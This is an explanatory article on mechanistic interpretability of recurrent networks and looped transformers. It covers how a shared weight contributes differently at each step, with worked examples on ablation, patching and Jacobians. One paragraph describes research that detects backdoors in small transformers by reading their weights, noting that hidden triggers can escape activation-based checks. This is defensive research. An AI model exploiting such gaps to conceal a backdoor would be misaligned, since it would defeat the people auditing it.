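# Reading the weights of recurrent networks when each weight is used at every step

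## Recurrent networks and the three ways a weight is reused

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as words, sound samples or sensor readings, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce the next hidden state. It uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at every step, so a network that reads a thousand words applies them a thousand times.

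Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internals to work out how it computes its output. Recurrent networks make this harder because they use each weight at every step, and a correct account of what a weight does at one step may be wrong for another. Language models raise the same problem because they apply one set of weights to every token (a word or part of one) that they generate and then read back.

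### The recurrent update

Two equations define the standard recurrent network:

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

y_t = V h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. The recurrent weight matrix W maps the hidden state at one step to the hidden state at the next. U multiplies the new input, b is a vector of constants, and V, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. The function f acts on each unit separately. It is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With p hidden units, W has p² entries, and W_ij connects unit j at one step to unit i at the next. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Ghojogh and Ghodsi, 2023) uses the same notation but adds a second constant to the output.

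Such networks can be very small. The Alignment Forum post *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* describes a family of ReLU networks, trained to report which position in a list of numbers holds the second-largest one. The smallest reads two numbers and has two hidden units. It has four weights in W, two in U, four in V and no constants, and it errs about once in 13,000 lists. A larger member of the family has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, so each of the 256 entries of W comes into use ten times per list. (The first use does nothing, since the hidden state starts at zero.)

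Designers reuse the same matrix at every step, though they could in principle give each step its own. Ghojogh and Ghodsi explain that a network with one shared function can generalise from one sequence length to another, which a network with a separate function for each length would not do.

### A transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits the text into tokens, turns each token into a vector and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers. It has no hidden state that passes from one token to the next.

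Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it adds in. These mixing proportions are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The trained weights are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. In a language model, attention can use only the current position and earlier ones, a restriction that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as causal masking. The second part, a feed-forward network or MLP, processes each position on its own.

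Both parts add their results to a running sum at that position rather than overwriting the vector they read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Early layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

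### Time steps, passes and tokens

A recurrent network reuses the weight matrix W over time. At each step, the network receives a new input x_t, and W acts on the hidden state that it helped produce one step earlier.

A looped transformer reuses weights over depth instead. It sends the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, count each execution of a layer as a "virtual layer", so two layers repeated eight times make sixteen. Huginn-0125, the main example in *LoopCD* (2026), has two layers before the loop, four layers that it runs 32 times, and two layers after the loop, so it stores the weights of 8 layers but executes 132. Some looped models, including Huginn, also feed the original input back in at the start of every pass. This is close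 to the recurrent update above, with the whole residual stream as the hidden state and the same x_t at every step.

An ordinary transformer has no loop within a single run. Generating text creates one, because the model produces a token, appends it to its input and runs again with the same weights. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, treat this token feedback and the looping of layers as complementary forms of recurrence. Token feedback makes possible a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before answering.

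The channel is much narrower than in a recurrent network, however, which passes its entire hidden state to the next step. A generating transformer, as *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) stresses, condenses its state into one token. The original English–German transformer worked with vectors of 512 numbers, but its vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens, so each token carried at most about 15 bits. Attention at the new position can still read what the layers computed at earlier positions, and because of the causal mask those vectors are the same as on the previous run. The 2024 paper's inference that the model generally has to begin its reasoning for the next token from scratch therefore seems too strong. However, the architecture does not let a late layer pass its result back to an early one. A result that first appears in layer 20 is available at later positions only from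 layer 21 upwards, unless the model writes it out as a token.

Transformers also share weights in a way that involves no feedback. Vaswani and colleagues use the same feed-forward weights at every position, though different ones in each layer. A single run on a 100-token prompt therefore uses each of those weights 100 times, but in parallel, and no result returns to the weight that produced it. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes networks by how often a path from an input to an output can cross the same weight. No path crosses a weight twice in a feed-forward or convolutional network, but in a recurrent network the count can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. By this criterion, a single run of an ordinary transformer belongs with the feed-forward networks (leaving aside models that,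 like the original, use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end). Looping its layers or feeding its output tokens back in puts it with the recurrent ones.

### One-step job and role

Each time a weight is applied, it multiplies the value of one unit and adds the result to the input of another. If W_ij is 0.5 and unit j holds 0.8, the weight adds 0.4 to the input of unit i. If unit j holds −0.6, the weight subtracts 0.3. This one-step operation is the same at step 1 and step 1,000, and anyone can read it from the matrix.

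A weight's role is what it contributes to the network's final output or behaviour. It might, for instance, help keep a number in memory or cancel an input that no longer matters. An interpreter wants to know this role, but can't determine it just from what the weight does in one step. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the program's variables. A reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Recurrent networks are harder to interpret than this comparison suggests, because what x and y stand for can change between steps while the instruction stays the same.

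This happens in trained models. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) froze a looped block that had learned to follow paths through a graph. By changing only the state that entered the block, they could make one more pass advance the answer by either one node or two. The weights, and therefore all the one-step jobs, were the same in both cases.

### Why read weights when activations are easy to record

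Interpreters study a network's weights because the weights, together with the architecture, determine what the network does on every input. Running the network and recording its activations shows only what happened on the inputs somebody tried. Olah argues that the space of possible inputs is far too large to explore, but that the weights are a finite description of the network's behaviour over all of it.

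The difference matters for detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, point out that methods based on activations require running the network on specific inputs, so they can miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. They trained a language model to read the raw weights of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters each, and answer questions about anomalies in them. Although its training set contained no backdoors, the model scored 0.93 on one common type of backdoor and 0.74 on backdoors that mostly bypass attention. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of tampered networks from clean ones.

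An earlier stage of the same work shows more about why weights are hard to read. Kabra and colleagues first trained their reader to predict a small network's output from its weights. It learned to carry out single matrix multiplications, but when it had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, which a classifier could reach without using the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% on unseen networks when ordinary code chained the operations together and the reader did only the multiplications. The reader had access to all the weights from the start, so the obstacle was composing the steps, and a recurrent network has many of them.

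Recordings of a network's activity are still useful when its weights can be read, because the weights determine how the network would respond to any state but not which states a given input produces. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections found from the weights alone with a circuit traced on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections found from the weights also appeared in the traced circuit, but that circuit contained other links that depended on the preceding words. Although this is only one prompt, and a favorable one, the result fits the sensible expectation that the strongest connections hold across many contexts while weaker ones need checking in each.

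### Jacobians, ablation and activation patching

Three tools connect a weight's one-step job to its effects. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the hidden state at one step on the hidden state at a later one. Write a_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b for the input to f. Then the Jacobian for a single step is

J_t = diag(f'(a_t)) W

where diag(f'(a_t)) is a matrix with the slopes of f along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula multiplies each row of W by the slope of the unit that the row feeds. For tanh the slope is 1 − h², where h is the unit's new value, a form that *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) uses. Suppose that W_ij is −0.5. If unit i ends the step at 0.6, its slope is 0.64 and the Jacobian entry is −0.32. If unit i ends at 0.95, close to its ceiling, the slope falls to about 0.10 and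 the entry to about −0.05. The weight hasn't changed, but the second state lets through less than a sixth as much of a small disturbance. With ReLU the effect is starker, because the slope is one for an active unit and zero for an inactive one.

The effect of a small change in h_k on h_t is given by the product of the Jacobians J_t J_{t-1} … J_{k+1}. According to Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, this product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps depending on whether the slopes and W together persistently reduce or enlarge the changes passing through them. A Jacobian describes small changes around one particular state and can be inaccurate for large ones. Many analyses therefore compute it at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

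Ablation means removing a unit, a weight or a connection and measuring what changes. A weight is usually set to zero. For activations, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four options: replace the value with zero, its average, noise, or a value from another input. Zero is the simplest, but it typically puts the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so the damage may reflect how unusual the state is more than how important the removed part was.

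*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) ablates one weight at a time. It sets the weight to zero, runs the model over a body of text and measures how far the predicted probabilities move at each token. This shows where the output depends on the weight, but not necessarily where the weight acted, since attention can carry an effect from an earlier position to a later one. A recurrent network has the same complication at every step. Setting an entry of W to zero removes all its uses at once, so the measurement gives only their joint effect. To separate the effects of individual uses, an analyst has to rewrite the loop as a chain of copies, one per step.

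Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that it is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its activations, runs the second for comparison, and then runs the second again with one of the stored activations in place of its own. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, patching that activation alone was enough to change it in this context.

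Ablation and patching can give opposite results for the same part without either being wrong, because ablation tests whether the part is necessary and patching tests whether it is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that neither result limits the other without further assumptions, and it attributes the disagreement to redundancy. If three units each carry enough information to decide the answer, patching any one of them flips the output, but ablating any one changes nothing because the other two remain. An analyst who ran only the ablation would wrongly conclude that none of the three units matters.

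## Why one shared weight contributes differently at each step

A shared weight contributes differently at each step even in a network with one unit and no nonlinearity. If the update is h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t, each input enters the hidden state at full size and is multiplied by w at every later step, so after k steps it contributes w^k times its original value. Over ten steps, an input shrinks to 0.35 of its original size if w = 0.9 and grows to 2.59 times that size if w = 1.1. If w = −0.9, each step also flips the sign, so an input's contribution has its original sign after an even number of steps and the opposite sign after an odd number.

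*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) uses the same case to show how strongly the state depends on w. If the unit starts at x_0 and receives no further input, its state after t steps is x_0 w^t, and the derivative of that state with respect to w is t x_0 w^{t-1}. The factor t appears because the weight is used t times, and each use contributes x_0 w^{t-1}. With x_0 = 1, the derivative after ten steps is 3.9 for w = 0.9 and 23.6 for w = 1.1.

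Here all the uses at least contribute equally and in the same direction. With two units, they need not.

### A two-unit example

Take the recurrent weight matrix

W = [[0, −a], [b, 0]]

with a = b = 1, no inputs and no nonlinearity. The hidden state starts at (1, 0), and the output y_t is the value of unit 2. At each step, b passes the value of unit 1 to unit 2, and −a passes the value of unit 2 back to unit 1 with its sign reversed. The last column below gives the derivative of the output with respect to b.

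| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 (output) | Output at a = b = 1 | Sensitivity to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | b | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | −ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −ab² | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | a²b² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | a²b³ | 1 | +3 |

A slightly larger b raises the output at step 1, lowers it at step 3 and raises it again at step 5. This pattern can't be predicted from b alone, because signals return to unit 1 only through the other weight, −a, which reverses their sign.

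Now suppose we are interested in 2y_1 + y_3, which equals 2b − ab². At a = b = 1, its value is 1 and its sensitivity to b is 2 − 2 = 0. Raising b to 1.01 only lowers the result to 0.9999, so ranking weights by sensitivity would put b last. However, setting b to zero reduces the result to 0, because no signal can reach unit 2 without it.

The result has zero sensitivity to the shared weight b because the effects of b at steps 1 and 3 cancel. If we label the weight b_1 at step 1 and b_3 at step 3, the result is 2b_1 − a b_1 b_3. (At step 2 the weight multiplies zero.) At a = b_1 = b_3 = 1, the sensitivity is +1 to b_1 and −1 to b_3. If the two could differ, raising b_1 to 1.1 and lowering b_3 to 0.9 would increase the result from 1 to 1.21, but no value of a single shared b can raise it above 1.

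### The gradient is a sum over uses

The same decomposition works for any recurrent network. Imagine that each step has its own copy of W, and let L be the loss or output that the analyst wants to explain. Changing the shared weight moves all the copies by the same amount, so by the chain rule its derivative is the sum of the derivatives for the copies. The copy of W_ij at step k affects L only by adding W_ij h_{k-1,j} to the input of unit i, which gives

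dL/dW_ij = Σ_k (∂L/∂a_{k,i}) h_{k-1,j}

where a_{k,i} is the input to unit i at step k, before the function f. Each term multiplies the value that the weight acted on by the amount that L depends on the receiving unit at that moment, including all later effects through the loop. Pascanu and colleagues call such terms "temporal contributions".

In the two-unit example, unit 1 holds 1 just before step 1. Adding a small amount to unit 2 at that step raises 2y_1 by twice that amount and lowers y_3 by that amount, so the net dependence is 1. The term is the stored value times this dependence, or 1 × 1 = 1. Just before step 3, unit 1 holds −1 and the dependence is again 1, so the term is −1. The sign change here comes from the stored value. In other networks it can come from the dependence, which contains the product of Jacobians for all the remaining steps.

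Ordinary training adjusts a shared weight using only the sum of its gradients across steps. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) state that in an unrolled network, all copies of a shared weight start at the same value and each receives the sum of the gradients of all copies. The copies therefore stay equal, and training can't correct the weight at one step without changing it at the others.

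The gradients from a shared weight's different uses often cancel. Training stops changing a weight when its gradient, summed over uses and training examples, is close to zero (leaving aside penalties on large weights). The gradients from individual uses can still be large and opposite in sign. A trained recurrent weight is usually a compromise between these uses, so a small total gradient is no evidence that the weight does little. The compromise needn't reduce performance much. When Liao and Poggio trained image classifiers with and without weight sharing across steps, the versions with shared weights kept most of their accuracy.

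### Units that switch off

A nonlinearity can remove some of these contributions. Suppose both units in the example apply ReLU. At step 2, unit 1 receives −1, which ReLU turns into zero, leaving both units at zero. Every later output is then zero, so 2y_1 + y_3 becomes 2b. Its sensitivity to b is now 2 instead of 0, although W and the starting state are the same.

An outside input can reopen the path by turning unit 1 on. If unit 1 also receives 1.5 from outside at step 2, its total is 0.5, which ReLU lets through. The output at step 3 is then b(1.5 − ab) = 0.5. Its sensitivity to b is −0.5, the sum of −1 from b's use at step 1 and +0.5 from its use at step 3. With an outside input of only 0.5, the unit would stay off and both terms would be zero.

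If the run with the 1.5 continues, unit 2 sends −0.5 back to unit 1 at step 4. Unless an outside input of more than 0.5 arrives at the same time, unit 1 is off and the signal stops there. In that case, the connection −a carries a signal at step 2 but has no effect at step 4 of the same run. In a larger network, each pattern of active and inactive units zeroes a different set of rows in the Jacobian for that step. Sixteen ReLU units have 65,536 possible patterns, although a trained network may produce only a few of them.

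### What reuse adds to ordinary dependence on context

In any neural network, a weight's contribution depends on context, because the weight multiplies different values on different inputs and later units may or may not pass the result along. If the network uses the weight only once, then for a given input the weight multiplies one value and has one effect on the output. A recurrent network uses the same weight at every step, so even for a single input the weight multiplies a series of values and has a series of effects.

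Weight sharing alone doesn't produce everything described above. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position of an image, so the filter's gradient is also a sum over uses. *Recurrence Is Weight Sharing Across Time, and It Costs You*, a blog post, points out that the filter acts on fixed input positions. In a recurrent network, an early use of a weight helps set the value that a later use multiplies.

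In a ReLU network whose pattern of active units stays fixed, the output is a sum over paths, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. If no path crosses a weight more than once, the output changes linearly with that weight. If a path crosses it repeatedly, the output contains terms such as w^10 or ab², and the effect of one use depends on the size of the others. In the two-unit example, the sensitivity to b_1 is 2 − a b_3, so it depends on the value of b at step 3.

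Neyshabur and colleagues measure the size of a network by adding up the squared products of the weights along all its paths. The second derivative of this measure with respect to a shared weight has two parts. The first adds up the weight's uses separately, and the second comes from interactions between pairs of uses on the same path. The second part is zero if no path uses the weight more than once.

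### Stored items that change form with age

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed number of steps. If the recurrence is linear, each step multiplies the hidden state by the same recurrent weights W, so an input that arrived s steps ago lies along the direction W^s U, where U holds the input weights. The same input therefore has a different representation at every age. If the network has to remember inputs over more steps than it has hidden units, the directions for different ages can't all be at right angles and may interfere. They call this temporal superposition.

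With a delay of three time steps, the network always needs four items, the one due now and the three still waiting. Sharma and colleagues gave it two hidden units. Early in training, at step 12,500, W had the eigenvalues 0.83 and 0.13, and the directions for items of different ages lay close to the direction the readout responds to. By training step 17,500, the eigenvalues were 0.68 ± 0.37i. A complex pair means that W rotates the state as well as rescaling it. In suitable coordinates, W turns every stored item by about 29 degrees at each time step and shrinks it to 0.77 of its previous size. After three time steps, an item has turned by about 86 degrees and lines up best with the readout, after which it keeps turning and shrinking.

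ReLU networks trained on inputs that are mostly zero do this more sharply. Their readout also applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training places waiting items where they would produce negative outputs. Only an item of age k produces a positive output. When an item is no longer needed, the network can make its values in both units negative, and ReLU erases it at the next step. The same four recurrent weights keep an item out of the output, deliver it and then delete it, depending on how long ago it arrived.

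Memory over time competes with memory for different inputs. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) counts each feature at each age as a separate item, so keeping d features up to a delay of τ steps requires d(τ + 1) items. Networks with two hidden units and five input features kept all five features at delay 0, three at delay 1, two at delay 2 and one at delays of 3 or more. They tended to keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it entirely. Sharma and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with 100 hidden units on 75 features and a delay of two steps. In all of them, items that were not due had a negative average effect on the readout, so the arrangement isn't limited to networks with two hidden units.

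A weight's role may change during a delay only when the delay's length is fixed. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that had to wait for an unpredictable time held an item in a persistent pattern of activity. A weight that maintains such a pattern could have much the same role at every step of the wait. Even so, retrieval may change how the item is encoded. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found that, in networks trained to store and recall a sequence, the states encoding the sequence lay on a doughnut-shaped surface whose geometry changed during recall.

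### Position stored as magnitude

A network can also mark an item's position by the size of the item's representation. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs). At every step, a GRU computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each hidden unit, which sets how much of the unit's old value the new one replaces. The network had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then write them out in order. It used the same weights for reading and writing, and while writing, it received each token it produced as its next input.

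The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 hidden units, reproduced 95% and 97% of the sequences exactly. They appear to store a token along the same direction wherever it occurs, at a scale that depends on its position. Giving each token a separate direction for each position would take 270 directions, far more than the number of hidden units. The networks' gates also close gradually during reading, which fits this account.

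Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show how such a memory works. It adds the first token's vector at full size and multiplies the scale by 0.4 for each later token, so after reading A, B and C it holds A + 0.4B + 0.16C. The output layer picks the largest component, A. When A returns as input, the model subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest component and therefore the next output. The factor must be below 0.5 so that the remaining tokens combined can't outweigh the next one to be output. The same input weights for token A add its vector to memory while the model reads the sequence and subtract it while the model reproduces the sequence.

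To test the account on trained networks, Csordás and colleagues changed one stored token into another by adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. A network with 64 units then wrote the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time. Moving a separate subspace for each position worked 0% of the time, and moving one for each pair of neighbouring tokens worked 1%. With the learned scaling factors fixed, accuracy fell to 21%.

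The evidence for storage by size is weaker in large networks. At 1,024 units, the scaled edit worked 94% of the time, but the edit based on separate subspaces worked 100% of the time, and the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions. A successful edit is therefore consistent with more than one form of storage, so the case for storage by size in the small networks also depends on the failure of the alternatives.

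### The objection from program loops

A programmer might reply that repeating an instruction doesn't make it ambiguous. The line "total = total + price" means the same thing every time a loop runs it, so one explanation is enough.

Comparing a recurrent weight to a line of code in a loop correctly describes what the weight does in one step. The line also has a single role in the whole program, but only because the programmer can state an invariant, a fact that holds before every pass. Here, the invariant is that "total" is the sum of the prices read so far. A recurrent weight has a single role under similar conditions. The analyst must be able to say what the connected units hold at each step, and the network must apply the same rule to them each time.

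Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a network that meets both conditions. Its hidden state has one eight-unit slot for each step of the sequence. New input enters the first slot. The recurrent matrix, fixed in advance, moves the contents of every slot to the next one, and an activation function then acts on them. The weights leaving the fourth slot always act on an input that arrived three steps earlier. The network applies these weights at every step, but any one input passes through each of them only once, so the interactions between uses disappear too.

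This network solved two standard memory tasks at both lengths tried, the longer involving 250 steps. Ordinary recurrent networks of the same size didn't solve either task reliably, and neither did orthogonal ones, whose recurrent weight matrix preserves the length of the state vector. However, the readable state needs 2,000 hidden units for a sequence of 250 steps, while recurrent networks usually have to fit the past into a state of fixed size. Dobson and Ragni ran untrained ordinary and orthogonal networks with 200 units for 100 steps and measured how many independent directions of input still affected the state. The number levelled off well below 200. Inputs from different steps had come to affect the state in similar ways, which makes it hard to attribute a unit's value to any one input.

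In a linear network, the objection can hold for the whole matrix without holding for each weight. "Turn the state by 29 degrees and shrink it" describes every step of the three-step memory network, but none of its four recurrent weights performs a rotation alone. The toy model of Csordás and colleagues shows why a readable state is useful. Its rule is always "add the current token at the current scale", with a negative scale during writing, so anyone who knows the scale needs only one description. Without knowing the scale, a reader would think the same input weights had two opposite roles.

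When a recurrent network's state also selects the rule, the network is more like a loop full of if-statements than a simple loop, with the same line running in different branches. ReLU units create such branches by switching on and off, and Wu and colleagues' frozen graph-following block advanced its answer by one or two nodes depending on the state that entered it. A weight in such a network may have one role within each branch, but testing this requires changing one use of the weight while leaving the others unchanged.

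## Unrolling the loop and testing each use of a weight

Unrolling the loop into a chain, with a separate copy of W for each step, lets an analyst change one use of a weight and leave the others alone. As long as the copies stay equal, the chain computes exactly the same thing as the loop. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) relies on this equivalence to track how a disturbance spreads over a fixed number of steps. An analyst can also use it to find out what each use of a weight contributes, by fixing the sequence length and the behaviour to explain, building and labelling the chain, measuring the effect of each use, grouping the uses that behave alike, and testing the groups on new and longer sequences.

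### Building the chain

The analyst has to choose a length for the unrolled chain. Short sequences are easier to analyse, but they must be long enough for the behaviour to occur. The analyst should measure the behaviour with a number that varies smoothly, such as the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. Accuracy is less useful because it changes only when the network's answer switches between right and wrong.

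Each copy of a weight then gets a label for its step. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the result as a graph plus a map that assigns every connection in the graph to a parameter. The connections that map to one parameter are the uses of that weight. The map is worth keeping because findings about single uses eventually have to be combined into a statement about the weight.

The chain grows with the length of the sequence. The AlgZoo network with 16 hidden units needs 2,560 labels for a list of ten numbers, and a network with 1,000 units would need a billion for 1,000 steps. In large networks, it makes sense to start with whole units or groups of units at each step. The aim is to find a circuit, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines as a subgraph of components that might drive the behaviour. The analyst decides how large a component is.

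### Gradient or intervention

The gradient is the measurement that needs the least compute. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the output with respect to every copy of every weight, and these derivatives are the terms of the sum over uses.

Multiplying each derivative by the weight makes it easier to interpret. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. This rescaling halves the weight from that unit to another and doubles the weight's gradient, so neither number means much alone, but their product stays the same. The product also estimates how much the output would fall if the analyst set the weight to zero at that one use.

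In the two-unit example above, with separate labels for the two uses of b that matter, the result was 2b_1 − a b_1 b_3. With all the weights at 1, ablation gives:

| Uses of b set to zero | Result | Change | Change that the gradients predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| Step 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 3 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The predictions for single uses are exact because no path through the chain crosses the same copy twice. In a ReLU network, they are exact only if the ablation also doesn't switch any unit on or off. The prediction for both uses together is wrong because the use at step 3 acts on a signal that the use at step 1 produced.

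Interventions are more reliable but need a separate run for every use. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to approximate activation patching. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), it linearises the computation and estimates all the effects in parallel. Gradients and interventions sometimes agree well. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* multiplied gradients by inputs in a recurrent network that controls a walking robot, and found that different sensory signals drove one hip at different moments of its recovery from a disturbance. This was consistent with the ablations, which made the robot less robust. A reasonable plan is to rank all uses by gradient, then ablate the top ones and a random sample of the rest, to catch uses that matter even though their gradient is close to zero.

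### One step or a window of steps

Saturation is one such wrong reason. Suppose that unit 1 holds a constant signal of 1 and that unit 2 has to store it. At each step, unit 2 takes the value tanh(b + ch), where h is its previous value and b = c = 2. Unit 2 starts at zero, and the output is its value after three steps.

| Uses of b set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| Step 1 | 0.999 |
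| Step 2 | 0.999 |
| Step 3 | 0.964 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.964 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0.958 |
| All three | 0 |

The output depends entirely on b, but neither the gradients nor single-step ablation shows this. The gradients, multiplied by the weight and added up, predict that removing all three uses would lower the output by less than 0.003. Removing any single use lowers it by no more than about 0.035, because either of the remaining uses can turn unit 2 on, after which c keeps it on.

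Larger networks behave like this too. *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* studied networks trained to make perceptual decisions. In the more complex ones, intact pathways could compensate for the silenced units, so the drop in performance was a poor guide to how involved those units had been. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, showed that networks with tightly balanced excitation and inhibition can compensate instantly, without any weight changing, until the loss upsets the balance.

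To catch uses that can substitute for each other, an analyst can ablate the weight over a window of consecutive steps. A ten-step chain has 55 possible windows, counting single steps, and a 250-step chain has 31,375, so testing them all is impractical on a large network. The analyst can instead widen the window until the effect stops growing, or match the windows to the phases of the task, such as input, delay and answer. However, a wide window can hide opposing effects. In the two-unit example, removing both uses lowers the result by 1, even though removing the use at step 3 alone raises it.

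Masking the input is an easy way to find which time steps to examine. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) tested a recurrent classifier with its weights fixed and set the input to zero either up to step 350 or after it. Early in training, the classifier relied on shortcuts in the first part of the sequence, but by the end of training it used the whole sequence. Masking shows when the useful inputs occur, but it doesn't test the recurrent weights, because W still acts on the hidden state during the masked steps.

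### Zero or mean replacement

An ablation has to replace the contribution it removes with something. Suppose unit 1 in the memory example holds 1 in half of the test runs and 0 in the other half, so the normal output is 0.999 or 0. Setting b to zero at all three steps gives 0 in every run, which damages only the runs with a signal. Replacing b's contribution with its average over the runs gives 0.995 in every run, which damages only the runs without a signal. The two methods therefore test different things, since unit 2 receives nothing under zero replacement and something uninformative under mean replacement. If every test run had contained the signal, the mean would have equalled the true contribution, and mean replacement would have made b look irrelevant.

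In a recurrent network, the experimenter must also choose which mean to use. Hidden states often drift over a sequence, so an average over all steps may not be typical of any step. An average over different inputs at the same step, or in the same phase of the task, is usually safer.

These choices can decide which circuit an analyst finds. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) concludes that the best circuit for a set of prompts isn't defined until one specifies the ablation method and the metric. On models with known algorithms, three automatic discovery methods recovered the circuit perfectly once their ablations matched those used to define the correct circuit. The same paper argues that a circuit specified by token position needs position-specific ablation. By the same reasoning, testing a claim about a weight's use at step 3 requires ablating the weight at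 that step only.

Every such test also creates a network that nobody trained. If an analyst alters W at one step out of ten, no single setting of the shared weights could produce the resulting network. Neyshabur and colleagues allow only changes that keep all copies equal, because they want changes that a real recurrent network could undergo. Untying a copy is still informative because the trained weights process the altered state at all the other steps. But as with any ablation, the altered state may be unlike those in ordinary runs. As precautions, an analyst can measure how far the altered state is from ordinary ones and repeat the test with a contribution copied from another run.

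### Effective connectivity from products of Jacobians

Ablation shows which uses of a weight affect the output, but not which routes those effects take. To study the routes, an analyst can use the product of the step Jacobians. Its entry in row i, column j is the sum of unit j's effects on unit i through all the routes between them. Neuroscientists call this effective connectivity, as opposed to the fixed connections in W.

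Take three ReLU units with the recurrent weights

W = [[1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0.5, −1, 0]]

Unit 1 retains its value, excites unit 2 with weight 1 and excites unit 3 with weight 0.5. Unit 2 inhibits unit 3 with weight −1. Outside inputs help determine which units are on, and unit 1 is on throughout. A change in unit 1 can reach unit 3 within two steps in two ways. It can stay in unit 1 for a step and then cross the direct connection, which contributes +0.5, or pass through unit 2, which contributes −1.

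| Unit 2 after the first step | Unit 3 after the second step | Two-step effect of unit 1 on unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | −0.5 |
| Off | On | +0.5 |
| On or off | Off | 0 |

If an outside input switches unit 2 off halfway through a run, unit 1 changes from inhibiting unit 3 to exciting it, although the direct connection from unit 1 to unit 3 stays at 0.5. In a LessWrong comment, Keane analysed one of the small AlgoZoo networks by masking W by the active units at each step and multiplying the resulting matrices.

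When every slope is 1, the Jacobian is simply W and the product is a power of W. For tanh units without constants, this happens at the origin, as *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* notes. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) asked how much they could learn from such powers alone, without running the network. They trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs to average noisy signals in four groups over five steps. A weighted sum over routes of all possible lengths gave an input-to-output map that correlated at 0.99 with the optimal solution, compared with 0.24 for W itself. On a task that required multiplication, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.03.

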